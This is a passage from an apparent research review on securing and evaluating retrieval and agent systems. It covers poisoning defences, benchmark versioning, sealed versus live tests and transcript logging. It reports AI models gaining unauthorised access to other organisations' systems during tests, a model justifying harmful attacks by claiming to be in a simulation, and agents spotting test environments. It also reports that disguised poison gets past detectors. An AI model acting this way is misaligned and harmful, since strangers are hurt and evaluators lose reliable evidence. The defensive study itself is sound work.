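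Not every omission is dangerous. The same model's advice was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases, as judged by another language model. Telling a small model to prioritize the new evidence raised its accuracy from 80.2% to 82.6%, so better instructions help only a little. A medical system could reduce the risk by showing the guideline text and its date beside the answer, so that a clinician can spot a missing condition.

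There is less evidence for law, but Ahmed and colleagues found that an outdated document could also overturn many correct answers there. Security researchers have measured how much poisoned text gets through when a system continuously adds new documents.

### Holding new pages for review

A system can copy new pages immediately but keep them out of its answers until a person or program has checked them. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, compared this policy with three faster ones. They put poisoned passages into a collection of 600 newsgroup posts and counted how often searches returned those passages while a slow, simulated checker was still working through its queue. At this stage, the checker made no mistakes.

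| Policy | Poisoned results (median) | Effect on harmless new documents |
|---|---|---|
| Show at once, never check | 49 | Visible at once |
| Show at once, hide if the check fails | 34 | Visible at once |
| Show for one second, then hide until checked | 7 | Visible at once, then usually missing for about 5 seconds |
| Check before showing | 0 | First visible after 6.3 seconds |

When the checker kept up with its queue, the two middle policies had three poisoned results each. The one-second limit therefore helps mainly when the checks fall behind, which an attacker might be able to cause by sending many documents at once.

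For medical advice, checking first is the better choice, because hardly any patient needs a guideline within six seconds of its publication. But a human review would take hours or days, and that delay would matter much more for emergency information.

These results also depend on the checker being right. When Xu and colleagues tried a real detector, it caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages of the type it had been tuned for, but only 4 of 64 after they disguised the passages with ordinary text. It also rejected 65 of 320 harmless documents. Once the detector approved a poisoned passage, no time limit removed it.

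A maintainer who later discovers a bad page also needs to know where it came from. In the test, removing everything from the same source lost about 83% of the clean documents. Removing a single upload batch lost about 43%, and removing exactly the affected items lost none. All three methods removed all of the poison, so recording the source and batch of each page lets maintainers correct mistakes while losing far fewer clean documents.

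Stricter screening can also damage the search itself. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tested a filter that rejected documents that repeated too many of the words in a query. Attackers repeat these words to rank higher, but relevant documents repeat them too. When poison contained just four words from the query, a strict setting reduced the share of searches returning such poison to 5.3% on one dataset and 0.3% on another. But the quality of clean results, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.465 to 0.082 on the first and from 0.267 to 0.065 on the second, which would make the search of little use to a doctor.

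### Dated releases and a fixed core

Publishing a benchmark in dated releases lets evaluators keep it current without changing it during a comparison. *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that handle office work and repair software. Its April 2026 release has 105 tasks, and the release's tasks, data and scoring programs stay fixed. New releases are planned every quarter to reflect changes in what people use agents for.

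The benchmark's mix of tasks is based on the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a public collection of add-on instructions for agents. The skills are grouped by purpose, and popular groups get more tasks. The agents work in simulated email, finance and other services, which record what each agent looks up or changes, so the scoring doesn't rely only on the agent's own account of its work. The best of 13 models passed 66.7% of the tasks.

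A safety benchmark could use the same release system, but it should choose its tasks differently. Popularity is a poor guide to danger, because a new attack may be rare when it matters most. Li and colleagues also dropped tasks that every model failed in a pilot run, since these don't help to rank models, but a safety test should keep a hostile page that succeeds against every model.

Scores from different releases aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. An evaluator can address this by running a fixed core set beside a changing live set. Suppose model A resists 90% of the core attacks and 85% of the live ones in March. In September, model B resists 94% of the core attacks but only 80% of that month's live ones. Model B is better against the old attacks, but its lower live score could mean either that it is worse against new attacks or that the attacks have become harder. If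 model A resists only 70% of the September live attacks, the attacks have become harder and B is the safer model.

The core set becomes less useful as developers learn its contents, so the evaluator should occasionally add attacks from the live set and give the updated set a new version number. Ahmed and colleagues plan a similar approach for their questions about changed advice, putting later changes in new versions with a changelog and keeping the version they used for their published results unchanged.

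Evaluators can update stored websites without starting again. Ishmam and Marino used six versions of each site but had people refine a general plan for each task on only one version. A stronger agent then used the plans to produce example solutions for every version, and succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks. An evaluator could use the same method to check that old tasks still work after adding a new version of a site.

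### Sealed or live tests

In July 2026, a Claude model acted against a real software project during a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with internet access (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). AISI found no resulting harm, but people who had never agreed to take part became targets, and it now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

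A test environment that is meant to be offline also has to be actually cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* accordingly advises testers to limit agents' permissions and test the emergency shutdown beforehand, and not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

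The main argument for live tests is that attackers keep inventing new attacks. A sealed environment contains only the attacks its makers chose to include. An agent that handles all of them may still fail on a new page, and the evaluator would learn of the failure only after the agent's users did. Live tests can also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as an unusual redirect or a server that treats agents differently.

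The other objection is that a model may recognise a sealed environment as a test and behave better than it would in real use. In one experiment, AISI cut off an agent's access to outside networks, except for its connection to language models, and asked it to find out why it was there. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out its operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research. A sealed system can therefore contain many clues, but an agent may not look for them unless asked.

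More realistic simulations can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced simulated runs that the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use. Copying real system settings and work histories may therefore add more realism than an open internet connection.

Using live web content doesn't solve the recognition problem either, because a model can mistake real people for part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often justified harmful actions by claiming, for invalid reasons, that it was in a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's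 reasoning mentions a simulation.

Sealed tests are better when an agent can run code, send messages or spend money, since a mistake on the live web can hurt strangers. An agent that can only read pages poses much less risk to others, so evaluators can use it to look for new attacks on live sites. They can then rebuild those attacks in a sealed environment and test more powerful agents there.

### Saving every page an agent reads

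To reproduce an attack, the evaluator needs the page exactly as the agent received it, and the live address may no longer return that version. The system should save each page when the agent reads it, along with the time, the address after any redirects and how the program identified itself to the site. If another model summarised the page first, the system should also save the summary, because that is the text the agent used.

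The storage needed is large but manageable for a big company. If each answer draws on ten pages of 200 kilobytes each, a million answers a day use about two terabytes of pages. The system can store less than that because many answers use the same pages, and it needs only one copy of each version.

How long to keep these records depends on how late an error may be discovered. A day might be enough for a sports score, but a patient may find out about a wrong dose months later. Anthropic's review of its own tests shows the value of keeping logs for months. A July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January, came to light only in August, when staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

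Saved pages also create a privacy risk, because they may include private messages or account details that the agent saw while logged in as the user. The operator can encrypt them, restrict who may open them and delete them after a set period. For the most sensitive pages, it could keep only a hash of the page and the time of capture. An investigator could then use the hash to check whether a copy from elsewhere matches the page the agent saw.
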